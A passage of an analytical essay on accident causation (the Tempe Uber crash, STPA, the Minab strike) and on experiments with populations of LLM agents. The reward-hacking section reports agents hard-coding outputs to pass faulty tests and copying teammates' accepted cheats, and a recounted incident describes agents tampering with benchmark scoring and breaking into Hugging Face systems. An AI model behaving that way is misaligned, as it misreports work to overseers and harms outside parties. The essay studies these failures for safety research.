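The NTSB did not present its investigation as a CAST analysis, but its findings fit a similar hierarchy. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, oversight and protection against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Several of these are as important as the operator's inattention by the difference-making test. Leaving Volvo's braking on would probably have prevented the death or made it less likely,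 even with the operator watching television.

### The person nearest the machine

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people in the operator's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who had only limited control over a complex system but absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and its makers.

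In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the term to Tempe, where prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide and the operator pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment. They also apply it to Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Elish argued that the autopilot had not malfunctioned by the standards of its certification, so the pilots were the only part of the system left to blame.

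The term fits Tempe only partly. Uber gave one person a monitoring task that people are known to do badly, removed the colleague who might have helped, and seldom checked how the work was going. But the operator also broke a clear rule, and paying attention would probably have prevented the crash. Kroll and colleagues advise investigators to assume that people in a system generally act in good faith and use their best judgement. That is a useful starting point, but it doesn't fit this case very well. Both the operator and Uber can be at fault, since the operator watched a show while driving and Uber ran a test that depended on operators not doing so.

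The phrase is most useful as a warning about remedies. Uber restored the second operator, added cameras that chime when the driver looks away, and kept Volvo's braking system on. If it had instead dismissed the operator and hired someone more conscientious, that person would have faced the same long, uneventful drives.

### Six lessons from older disasters

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers are repeating mistakes that other industries made long ago. They draw six lessons, each with examples from past disasters and a parallel in AI. Some of the parallels have more evidence than others.

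| Lesson | Past disaster | Parallel in AI | Support for the parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | The Challenger space shuttle | A health algorithm that used cost to measure illness | Good: researchers measured the effect |
| Incentives override safety | The Boeing 737 MAX | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers cannot block them | Weak: no specific case |
| Constant haste uses up safety margins | The submarine USS Scorpion | The "AI race" and rapid product cycles | Weak: no harm traced to haste |
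| Bad news does not reach decision-makers | Silicon Valley Bank | Research on Instagram's effect on teenage girls | Moderate: testimony from a former employee |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl | Companies treat benchmarks and filters as proof of safety | Sound in principle, but with a poor example |
| Organisations push responsibility onto operators | Air France 447 | The Tempe crash | Good, with the reservations above |

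The health algorithm is the real counterpart of the fictional hospital's algorithm. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because less money had been spent on their care for the same conditions. Kroll and colleagues add that its developers were explicitly worried about bias but did not see that using cost to measure need would introduce it. The case is a good example of poor risk perception, since more concern about bias would not have been enough.

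The Tempe crash is better evidence about incentives and haste than the general remarks about the AI industry, because Uber's switch to a single operator in each car let it run more cars but removed a safeguard. The NTSB did not show that Uber was rushing to meet a deadline, though, so the case supports the lesson about incentives better than the one about haste.

Silicon Valley Bank is an imperfect example of suppressed bad news, because people who could have acted on the news received it and explained it away. The bank's risk department ran a test that showed how vulnerable the bank was to rising interest rates, then changed the assumptions in its model. Instagram is a better example. Frances Haugen, a former employee of its owner, Meta, testified that the company systematically ignored its own researchers' findings about harm to girls' mental health.

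Kroll and colleagues use a security program whose update crashed computers around the world to show that safe components can make an unsafe system. But the update was improperly formatted, so this was a faulty component whose effects spread. The disabled cars on the ferries are a better example. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) make the same point about current AI. They call safety "an emergent property of the deployment stack", where the stack is the model together with the tools, people and organisations around it. They warn that a human reviewer who lacks the time, evidence or authority to overrule the AI provides little protection. They describe their article as a perspective and offer no new measurements.

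Kroll and colleagues also call the victim in Tempe a bicyclist, although Herzberg was on foot. The error doesn't affect their argument about blame, but it matches the car's last classification of her, and the software failed to predict her path partly because she was a pedestrian.

A wider problem is that studying disasters leaves out the many companies that have hurried, or rewarded growth, without causing one. Researchers would need to count these companies too to find out how dangerous such habits are. Kroll and colleagues do discuss organisations with unusually good safety records, which tend to investigate small irregularities and reward maintenance. This gives the lessons some support but does not show how much each habit matters.

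### The strike on a school in Minab

An attack early in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, raises similar questions, but there is much less public evidence about it. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven, a military targeting system with AI from Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

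If the press reports are right, outdated intelligence gave somebody a false process model, and the warnings were feedback that nobody acted on. Palantir's denial could also be true, because software can work correctly on old information. An investigator cannot assume that the software contributed just because it was part of the system. Whether it did depends on who saw which information, how long they had to check it, and whether they could stop the strike. The official findings do not yet include these details.

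### Can the theory be wrong?

Much of this thinking goes back to *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways operators don't expect or cannot see. Tight coupling means that one event follows another so quickly that there is little chance to intervene. Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

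Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, objected that the theory covers few accidents and is hard to test, because Perrow gave no clear way to measure complexity or coupling. After an accident, almost any system can look complex and tightly coupled. Hopkins also re-examined Three Mile Island and concluded that ordinary management failures explained it. A defender of Perrow could reply that engineers can measure some aspects of complexity and coupling in advance, for example how long operators have to correct a mistake. That would make part of the theory testable, but it would not show that accidents are inevitable.

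Kroll and colleagues draw on Perrow's idea that components interact in unforeseen ways. Yet they call it a misconception that disasters result from inherently unforeseeable interactions, because people usually knew about the hazards beforehand. The Tempe crash supports the second view. Uber trained its operators to watch for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely saw such pedestrians.

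Leveson's approach does not need Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable, since its purpose is to prevent them, but it is also hard to test. Leveson and Thomas say that STAMP covers all causes, including the component failures that older models describe. If so, no accident could count against it. STAMP is better understood as a way of organising an investigation, and the fair test is whether people who use it find more of the important hazards.

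### Hindsight and judgement

Dekker points out in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* that investigators know how the accident ended, which gives them knowledge that the people caught up in it did not have. Richard Booth, a professor of health and safety, goes further in *IOSH conference 2012 warp factor*, arguing that nobody can eliminate hindsight bias, including investigators who believe they have.

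The Tempe investigation shows how the problem arises. To find out when the operator could have seen Herzberg, a police officer drove at 5 mph towards a colleague standing beside the road with a bicycle, and reported seeing the colleague from 637 feet away. But the officer knew to look for someone. In *Death By Uber Part 2*, Green criticises the police for this test and for applying ordinary drivers' reaction times to a person supervising an automated car. The NTSB's estimate of two to four seconds is more cautious because it took account of the bend in the road and where drivers normally look. Even so, it applies to an attentive driver, and the NTSB's discussion of complacency suggests that long stretches of monitoring make such attention hard to sustain.

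STPA avoids some of this bias because analysts use it before anything has gone wrong, but examples written afterwards don't have that advantage. It is easy now to put "the car does not brake for a person in its path" in a table, but much harder to know whether Uber's engineers would have traced that entry to the deleted tracking history.

Two papers by Thomas suggest that the results may also depend on who does the analysis, so two teams could list different causes. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas (2024) tells newcomers they need training and practice with a qualified instructor. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal way to look for causes, partly to help beginners who may get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

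Leveson and Thomas have a partial answer. If an analyst mistakes a command for feedback, the analysis may miss a problem at the third step but should catch it at the fourth, which covers feedback. This protects against labelling errors, but it does not help if nobody thinks of the relevant situation. Giving several teams the same design, keeping them apart and comparing their lists would directly test how much the analyst matters.

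### Doing without probabilities

STPA is a worst-case method. It identifies an unsafe action even if the designers have already added a safeguard, and it does not estimate how often the action will occur. Users can rank hazards by how serious the losses would be, but a company that can afford to fix only five of fifty problems also wants to know which are likely.

Leveson and Thomas would reply that a precise but baseless figure is worse than none, and the 787 battery is a good example. Their argument is stronger for rare events and new software, where nobody has enough experience to make an estimate, than for events whose frequency engineers can measure.

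Uber's braking rule was a case of this kind. The car could fail to brake for a real person, or it could brake violently for something harmless. STPA would identify both dangers, but choosing between them requires knowing how often each would occur and how much harm it would do. After the crash, Uber removed the rule that suppressed braking and reported no increase in false alarms at its new top speed of 25 mph. This is the kind of evidence needed to make that choice, although it does not show what would have happened at 45 mph. Measurement can therefore help rank the dangers that STPA finds.

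### Does it find what other methods miss?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that those methods found and many more, often involving software or accidents without a component failure. They also say that it took much less time and money. In some cases, they say, a real accident had happened that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA identified its cause.

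The hidden accidents are the best part of this evidence, because they reduce the influence of hindsight and give the methods something definite to find. But the claim comes from the people who developed and teach STPA, and they refer readers to presentations at their own workshops. A longer list of causes is also not necessarily better, since some of the extra causes may be trivial.

Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues applied both STPA and failure modes and effects analysis, a traditional method of checking how each component could fail, to a system for preventing car collisions. They reported in 2019 that the two methods gave similar results. This is only one case study, but it counts against the idea that STPA always finds far more than traditional methods.

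In *Models and methods for collision analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2019) used the Tempe crash to compare eight methods of explaining accidents. They recommended using AcciMap, which charts causes at levels from government to the equipment involved, alongside a map of the people and organisations at each level. AcciMap is also a systems method, but it comes from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, not Leveson. The recommendation rests on expert judgement, as the RAC Foundation's version of the study (2019) makes clear, not on a trial in which separate teams used different methods. It supports looking beyond the driver and the car, but gives no particular reason to prefer CAST.

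## Experiments on groups of AI agents

Researchers can rerun a group of AI agents hundreds of times, changing one thing each time, to test directly what effect interaction has. They could not do this with the Tempe crash, for example by adding a second operator to the car. In most of these experiments the models' weights never change, so when an agent starts to behave differently, the cause is either chance or its input text, some of which comes from other agents.

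### Agreeing on a letter

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, used the naming game, a standard way to study how a group can settle on a word or a greeting without anyone in charge. In their main version, 24 agents run on the same model. Software picks two at random, and each chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt lists its last five rounds, with both players' choices and the score. The prompt describes a game between two players and doesn't mention the other 22 agents, so an agent has a reason to match its partner but none to seek agreement across the group.

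The groups agreed anyway. At first, several letters were about equally popular and matches were rare. Then one letter pulled ahead and took over completely. With three of the four models, this took no more than 15 population rounds, each consisting of as many pairings as there are agents. Groups of 200 agents also agreed. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they settled on A. Individual preferences are enough to explain this result, because nearly every agent prefers A even on its first turn.

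The choice between Q and M is harder to explain. Llama 3.1 70B chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 first rounds, which could be chance, yet groups of agents running on it favoured M. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias and traced it to the first three rounds. After the first round, agents treated the two letters nearly alike, almost always keeping their letter if it had matched their partner's and switching if it hadn't. The difference appeared after two failures in a row. Agents that had switched from Q to M and failed again went back to Q 45% of the time, while those that had switched from M to Q and failed again went back to M 85% of the time. By the third round, 56% of choices were M, and each extra M made the next partner more likely to choose it.

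The agents were therefore unbiased only in that they had no preference before the game began. Their lopsided response to failure was already in the weights, but asking a single agent for a letter 10,000 times would not reveal it. It appears only when the prompt contains certain histories, which group play constantly produces. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, later found that interaction can also strengthen or reverse a preference that agents start with.

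Ashery and colleagues then tested how firmly a group holds on to its letter. They filled every agent's memory with successful rounds on one letter and added agents that always chose the other. These committed agents resemble the person with a threshold of 0 in Granovetter's crowd, who acts regardless of what others do. The rest of the group switched completely only when the number of committed agents exceeded a critical value.

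The critical share of committed agents ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67%, a majority, with Llama 2. The Llama 3 groups had 48 agents, so one committed agent was enough. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned Q for M without any committed agents. In an earlier, comparable experiment with people, the critical share was 25%.

Differences between the models may not account for all of this range. The Llama 3 agents remembered only three rounds, while the others remembered five, and a shorter memory probably makes a group easier to tip because a few unusual encounters can fill it. Memory length did not vary within a given model, and there it took a larger minority to overturn the letter the group would have favoured anyway.

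### Did the models already know the game?

The naming game has a long scientific literature, which is probably in language models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that the agents might simply be reproducing that literature. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the rules resembled anything in social science. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a choice that had succeeded. Fewer, though still many, predicted that the players would converge on one choice.

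Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation's code reduces an agent's list of options to the last letter that matched. If so, the finding that agents repeat successful letters is trivial.

The original team, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), answered both objections in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They asked the models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. If every pair kept the first letter that worked, as the models recommended, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. They add that a memorised script could not explain why committed minorities succeed, or why Llama 3.1 groups drop a letter that is working. Cutting down the list of options treats all letters alike, so it can't explain the collective bias either.

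The reply is convincing about the bias, because M's win over Q in groups running on one particular model could not be predicted from a textbook. It is also right that group agreement does not follow from simple advice about pairs. Suppose agents always kept their letter after a match and always took their partner's letter after a mismatch. Two mismatched agents would swap letters, so the number of agents using each letter would never change, and a divided group would stay divided.

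The argument from minorities is weaker. An agent that chooses whatever its recent partners have used most often would switch to a committed minority's choice after meeting enough of the minority's members, and a model could have learned that rule from its training text. The experiments don't show whether the models worked out how to respond to a changing group or remembered a rule for doing so. The reply concedes that contamination is still hard to rule out in general. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) suggests that the problem is common. It tested the instructions from 576 studies of simulated societies on six models, which recognised the goal of the simulation 65.2% of the time, especially when the setting was a classic game.

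This is a serious problem for anyone who uses AI agents as stand-ins for people, which Ashery and colleagues say they do not. It matters less for claims about emergence, because an emergent property depends on how parts interact, regardless of where the parts' behaviour comes from. People also learn how to behave in groups, and Barrie and Törnberg themselves cite evidence that economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in such games.

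David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, in work reviewed in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), propose a stricter test. They distinguish structure that arises among simple parts from structure in systems trained on complex data. They argue that impressive behaviour is not enough to establish emergence in trained systems, and that researchers should also find a simpler internal description that predicts the behaviour without all the details of the weights. They were writing about the abilities of single models, but the test is also reasonable for groups whose members already have so much knowledge.

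### A test that no correct program can pass

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether agents learn reward hacking from one another. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models, and wrote down the design, the planned analysis and a predicted range of results before each one.

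Every agent received a programming problem with a faulty test. For example, the problem might be to write a program that adds two numbers, with a test that expects 2 + 2 to equal 5, so every correct program fails. An agent could cheat by writing a program that adds normally but returns 5 when both inputs are 2. Agents were instructed not to do this. If they could not complete the task, they were to write "ABORT" and explain why. An honest agent could either abort or submit a correct program and fail the test.

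Agents in teams could also open a shared record of their teammates' programs. In most experiments, software labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not, so it accepted cheating programs and rejected correct ones.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that work passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
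| A teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
| A new problem with an empty record, after an accepted cheat on an earlier problem | 70% |
| A new problem with an empty record, after an empty record on the earlier problem | 32% |
| A cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents | 44% |
| No cheating neighbour in such a network | 2% |

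To study the labels, Vaid planted a real cheater's program in the record and changed one feature at a time. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled "accepted", and most still copied it when it was labelled "rejected". Copying fell when Vaid added a line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each program and chose the label. It rejected nearly every cheat, and 34% of the agents who then saw a rejected cheat went on to cheat. Vaid takes this as evidence that rejection gives little protection. But about a third of agents also cheated in some conditions where the record was empty. If the reviewer experiment had the same baseline rate, seeing a rejected cheat barely increased cheating. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different experiments.

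A warning from an honest agent in the team's chat reduced cheating when the record had no labels, but largely failed once the system had accepted the cheat. A note in the record did not help either. Vaid recommends that systems accept a program only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before they accept it. Nobody has yet tested deleting rejected cheats from the record.

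The habit carried over to new problems. Some agents were given the second problem later in the same conversation, and others started afresh with notes from the agent that had solved the first. Either way, the text the model read contained some trace of the earlier work, so the habit could have carried over without any lasting change in the model.

In the largest experiment, Vaid placed 256 agents in a network and planted one cheater. In one arrangement, the agents formed a 16-by-16 grid whose edges joined up, so that each had six neighbours. In the other, the connections were random. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated far more often than the rest. This comparison is a little weaker than the ones with planted records, because Vaid chose only the first cheater and the agents' own behaviour then determined who was exposed. But all the agents ran on the same model and could not choose their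 neighbours, so it is hard to see what besides exposure would have made neighbours so alike.

The evidence is weaker than the total of 20,111 agents suggests. An agent that worked for four rounds is counted four times, and the 9,167 agents counted in the large networks were really 2,292, about enough to fill nine networks. Four-fifths of the total also ran on a single model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Even so, the gap between 7% and 94% is far too wide to be sampling error.

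### Context, interaction and model

Vaid describes the cheating in the first round, before any agent had seen a teammate's work, as spontaneous. But belonging to a team may not explain it, because the team agents had also read a sentence, not shown to the lone agents, saying that a program would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. To separate the two effects, Vaid gave the sentence to 68 agents working alone, and 30 cheated. Vaid placed another 68 agents in a team with an empty record but without the sentence, and 4 cheated.

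The sentence, rather than the team, therefore explains the difference. Calling the cheating "spontaneous" is misleading, because the experimenter's instructions prompted it, even though no teammate did. The agents had one rule against tailoring a program to the tests and one sentence saying that passing the tests was what counted, which is similar to instructions many office workers have received.

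Much of the rest is also an effect of context, meaning the text an agent reads, rather than of full interaction between agents. Experiments with planted records measure how a single agent reacts to evidence of what others have done, since the "teammate" who wrote the record never responds. Agents do interact in the live teams and networks, where one agent's program goes into the record that the next one reads, and a cheat can spread to agents that never saw the original. The group adds a route by which a rare event can reach many agents, but each agent's response still comes from the model.

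That response varies widely between models. When Vaid gave other models the same file containing the accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, and the social pressure had no visible effect. "Mere exposure", in Vaid's phrase, is therefore not enough to spread cheating among agents in general.

No one company's models can be assumed immune to copying cheats. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested copying differently and found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats very often, while an OpenAI model almost never did. They also note that a model may fail to copy a cheat because it can't follow how the cheat works, so a low rate isn't always a sign of good character. That explanation doesn't fit a capable model that correctly reports a broken test, but both points make any ranking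 of models unreliable outside the setting that produced it.

Whether agents cheated also depended on the problem. On the second problem that Vaid ran on the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so there was no cheating to spread. The same model may cheat on one problem and not on another. The 44% figure therefore applies only to particular problems, and an engineer could not use it to forecast how cheating will spread in another team.

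Each of these causes passes the difference-making test. Changing the instructions changed how many lone agents cheated, changing the label changed how many copied, and changing the model could stop the copying. An explanation of the 94% needs at least an accepted cheat in the record and a model disposed to follow it, because neither would have been enough alone.

### Looking inside an agent under social pressure

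When an agent reads about a teammate's cheat, its weights stay the same but its activations change, and researchers can measure those activations. Vaid did this with Llama 3.1 8B, using a difference-of-means probe. Like representation engineering, this method finds the direction in which a model's average activations differ between two sets of examples. The probe then scores new activations by how far they lie along that direction, without changing them. Vaid built the probe on separate problems, so that it could not succeed just by recognising the test problems, and applied it at the tenth layer. The score was higher after exposure to an accepted cheat, at 0.49 against 0.35.

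The behavioural experiments show that a label in a shared file changes what agents do. The probe results help explain why, because they suggest that the file shifts the model's internal state in a direction that researchers can identify beforehand. Researchers need the team's record to know that a teammate's program caused the shift, and they need the activations to tell whether the program changed how the model processed the problem or merely gave it code to copy.

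A higher probe score goes along with exposure to a cheat, but this doesn't show that the shift in activations produces the cheating. To test that, researchers would have to push the activations in the same direction without showing the model a cheat, and see whether it cheats anyway. Llama also gave a single reply to each problem, with no tools, so it wasn't working as an agent. Most of the findings about teams come from gpt-5.6-luna, which Vaid could use only through OpenAI's online service, so it is unknown whether the same shift happens inside that model. The result goes some way towards the kind of internal evidence that Krakauer and colleagues ask for, though it describes the state of one model and not the organisation of a group.

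### Who is connected to whom

In the original naming game, any agent could meet any other, which is true of few organisations. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) repeated the game on several kinds of network with up to 100,000 agents. Running live models on that scale would be far too expensive, so they used tables, extracted from four models, that give the probability of each choice for every possible memory. Flint and colleagues had found that such tables closely reproduce the behaviour of live groups.

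The networks ranged from one in which any two agents could meet to one in which each agent had the same four partners throughout. Two networks in between had uneven numbers of connections, and one of these had hubs with dozens of partners. The agents chose between the two words in a pair, such as "she" and "he", and there were eleven pairs.

Sparse networks usually took longer to reach agreement, up to twelve times as long. Small neighbourhoods can settle on a word that the rest of the population is abandoning, and be slow to give it up. Network structure rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With 100,000 agents, "she" always won when every agent could meet every other, and "he" always won when each agent had four partners.

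Large populations of Llama 3.1 agents choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed when everyone could meet, but they agreed in every run when each agent had four fixed partners. Passaro and colleagues then kept four partners per agent but reshuffled the connections before every encounter, and the agreement disappeared. The tables of probabilities were identical in all three cases, and the last two also had the same number of partners. Meeting the same partners repeatedly therefore made the difference, and this is a relation between agents rather than a property of any one agent.

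The position of committed agents mattered in every condition the researchers tested. On the network with hubs, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn an established word was 3% if they occupied the hubs, 16% if they sat at random positions and 35% if they occupied the least connected ones. The best-connected agents have about twelve times as many partners as the least connected, so they take part in about twelve times as many encounters. An attacker could overturn an established word by placing a few committed agents at the hubs, without deceiving or breaking into any other agent.

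The effect of limiting which agents could meet also depended on the model. With Phi-4, a model from Microsoft, the median share needed to overturn the favoured word was 29% when all the agents could meet but only 13% when each had four partners. With Llama 3.1, it rose from 24% to 31%. A safety test that lets all the agents mix freely could therefore overestimate or underestimate how robust a group will be once it is arranged in a network.

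These results describe tables of probabilities for two words, and real agents have more to say to each other. Experiments with live models on networks have been much smaller. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, used eight networks of 16 agents, each with three neighbours and ten letters to choose from. Cheating also differs from choosing a word in the naming game, where no rule forbids either option. A cheater at a hub would reach more agents than one at the edge, but would not necessarily persuade them, which is Vaid's second problem.

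### No people, no wages

These groups are hardly sociotechnical systems by the definition used for the hospital and the tax office, because they contain no people. Every player in the naming game and every teammate in Vaid's experiments was software. A human colleague who saw a correct program rejected might have asked who wrote the test. An experiment without people can't show whether a person would have stepped in, as nurses and technicians did with SepsisWatch.

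The experiments also leave out the organisation. Vaid found that a sentence about what counts as accepted work could make many agents cheat, but an experimenter wrote that sentence. In a company, somebody would have chosen the rule, perhaps because hidden tests cost money or a deadline was close. An analyst of the Dutch benefits scandal would want to know who chose such a rule and whether anyone could have overruled them, but the experiments begin after that decision.

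The incentives in these experiments existed only as text. Points in the naming game had no monetary value, and the cheater whom an audit "penalised" lost nothing, whereas the Durham miners shared a bonus in real money. The nearest equivalent for a model is training, which changes its weights according to the rewards it receives. Hu and colleagues produced their first cheaters by training models with a grader that the models could fool. The other agents then copied the cheats without further training. If a company trains models on its agents' work, cheats that spread through a team would become part of the next model's training, but these experiments were too short to show this.

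Agents in deployment also have more freedom than agents in an experiment, which makes influence harder to identify. Passaro and colleagues recount an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, worked together to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark, and ended up breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that in cases of this kind, agents would probably not have found the message board where others shared their exploits unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how strongly cheating spread between agents. Vaid could rule out this explanation by deciding which agents saw a cheat, but investigators of a real incident would need records of what each agent was doing before it read the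 first message.

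## Predicting a group from the measured responses of its members

Passaro and colleagues could simulate 100,000 agents because they replaced the live model with a table of one agent's responses. Such tables give reductionists a good reply to the claim that groups have to be studied as wholes. If researchers measure how a single agent responds to every situation the group might put it in, they should be able to calculate what the group will do. These measurements are hardly possible with people, who would remember earlier trials if put in the same situation 200 times. A language model with fixed weights retains nothing between prompts, so the main difficulty is knowing what to measure.

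### Two contacts in ten, or twenty in a hundred

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) studies how political posts spread through networks of 1,000 agents, all running on Mistral 7B, a small open model. A few randomly chosen seed agents share a post at the start. In each round, software asks every agent with a new sharer among its contacts whether it will share the post too. The prompt describes the agent as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, shows the post, and gives the number of peers the agent follows who support it. The agent answers yes or no. If it answers no, the software asks again when more of its contacts share. The cascade ends when a round adds no new sharers.

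An agent's response function, f(m,k), is the probability that it shares a post when m of its k contacts have shared it. Baumann and Starnini measured this by sending the model each prompt 200 times and counting the yeses. They did this for nearly every number of contacts up to 155, which took about two million queries per post.

The probability that one of these agents shares a post depends on more than the fraction m/k of its contacts who have shared it. It was at most 0.01 for all four posts when 2 of 10 contacts had shared, but between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Many older models of contagion assume that only the fraction matters and so treat these two cases as the same, which is badly wrong for these agents.

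Whether an agent shares depends on how many contacts it has as well as how many of them have shared. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about six or seven of them had, or roughly 30%. An agent with 152 contacts needed 12 to 18 sharers, or roughly 10%. Well-connected agents need more sharers, but a smaller fraction of their contacts. Evidence about people is mixed. Baumann and Starnini cite research in which the fraction of contacts that led people to adopt Skype did not seem to depend on how many contacts they had, and other research in which well-connected Twitter users were less likely to share any given message.

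### From one agent to a cascade

Baumann and Starnini used mean-field theory to predict the whole network's behaviour from the response function. The theory replaces each agent's particular contacts with an average contact, which avoids tracking 1,000 agents individually.

The calculation first accounts for an agent having more than one chance to share. If an agent has a 0.2 chance of sharing after its first contact shares and a 0.4 chance after its second, the chance that it declines both times is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the chance that it has shared by then is 0.52.

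Next, suppose that every contact has the same probability of being a sharer, which at the start is the fraction of seeds. This gives the chance that an agent with ten contacts sees no sharers, one, two and so on. Combining those chances with the response function, and averaging over agents with different numbers of contacts, produces a higher probability that a contact is a sharer. The calculation repeats with each new probability until the probability stops changing, which is the same kind of point at which Granovetter's riot stops growing. The result gives the final size of the cascade.

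The table gives the measured chance that an agent shares a post after one contact has shared it, and the theory's prediction of the percentage of seeds a post needs to reach half the agents. Agents have two contacts on average in the sparse network, five in the denser one and about six in the one with hubs.

| Post | Chance after 1 of 2 contacts | Chance after 1 of 3 contacts | Seeds needed: sparse | Seeds needed: denser | Seeds needed: with hubs |
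|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 0.69 | 0.23 | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| "Migration must be limited." | 0.41 | 0.20 | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | 0.04 | 0.02 | More than 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |

Extra connections help three of the posts spread, but the gun-rights post needs more seeds on the denser network than on the sparse one. This is because agents with only two or three contacts nearly always share the post once they see that one contact has, and the denser network has fewer such agents.

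When Baumann and Starnini ran the cascades with live models, the results closely followed the predictions, including the number of seeds at which a cascade suddenly became large. The police post, and to a lesser extent "Migration must be limited", spread slightly earlier than predicted. This is a little surprising, because the live agents received the same prompts as in the measurements.

The close match was to be expected, because each live decision was a separate query that depended only on the post, m and k, and the table included all three. The comparison does show that 200 queries per prompt were enough and that replacing real contacts with average ones made the predictions only slightly less accurate. This averaging might reduce accuracy more in networks where an agent's contacts also follow one another, as friends often do, because the theory assumes that this is rare.

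### When one sharer is enough

A simplified calculation shows why the gun-rights post can spread from so few seeds. Take a random network, in which any two agents are equally likely to be connected and each has z contacts on average. Suppose that a single contact sharing the post makes an agent share it with probability q, however many contacts the agent has.

An agent that has just shared exposes its other contacts to the post. One might expect it to have z − 1 of them, since the post reached it through one contact already. But a post is more likely to reach agents with many contacts, and on a random network this raises the average to exactly z. Each new sharer therefore produces about qz more, and a small seed grows if

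qz > 1.

Using the chances for an agent with three contacts, on the sparse network where z = 2:

- For the gun-rights post, q = 0.82 and qz = 1.64. Ten new sharers lead to about 16 more, then 27, then 44.
- For the police post, q = 0.23 and qz = 0.46. Ten new sharers lead to about five more, then two, then one.

The real q is not the same for every agent. For the gun-rights post it is 1.00 with two contacts and 0.82 with three, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that it falls below 0.2 with four. The general condition comes from the sociologist Duncan Watts. In the form given in *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion*, a small seed grows if the sum of

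k(k − 1) × q(k) × P(k)

over all values of k is greater than z, where P(k) is the share of agents with k contacts and q(k) is their chance of sharing after one contact has. If q is constant, the sum on a random network is qz², which gives the simpler rule.

Baumann and Starnini put the measured responses into the general condition and divided by z, which makes the critical value 1 again. They got 0.79 for the gun-rights post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the others. The gun-rights post comes close to the critical value but stays below it, so it should not spread across the network from a single seed, although the simplified calculation implies it could. With about 16 seeds among 1,000 agents, however, enough agents see a second sharer for the post to reach roughly 73% of the network.

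### Where prediction fails

Baumann and Starnini also tried to predict the cascades without using the number of contacts. They averaged the response curves for all the values of k in a network and gave every agent the average. On the network with hubs, this predicted that posts would need at most 1% of agents as seeds to set off a large cascade, but they actually needed between 4% and 13%. Most agents in that network have three to five contacts, but the average weights every value of k equally, so values of ten or more make up 94% of it even though only 11% of agents have that many contacts.

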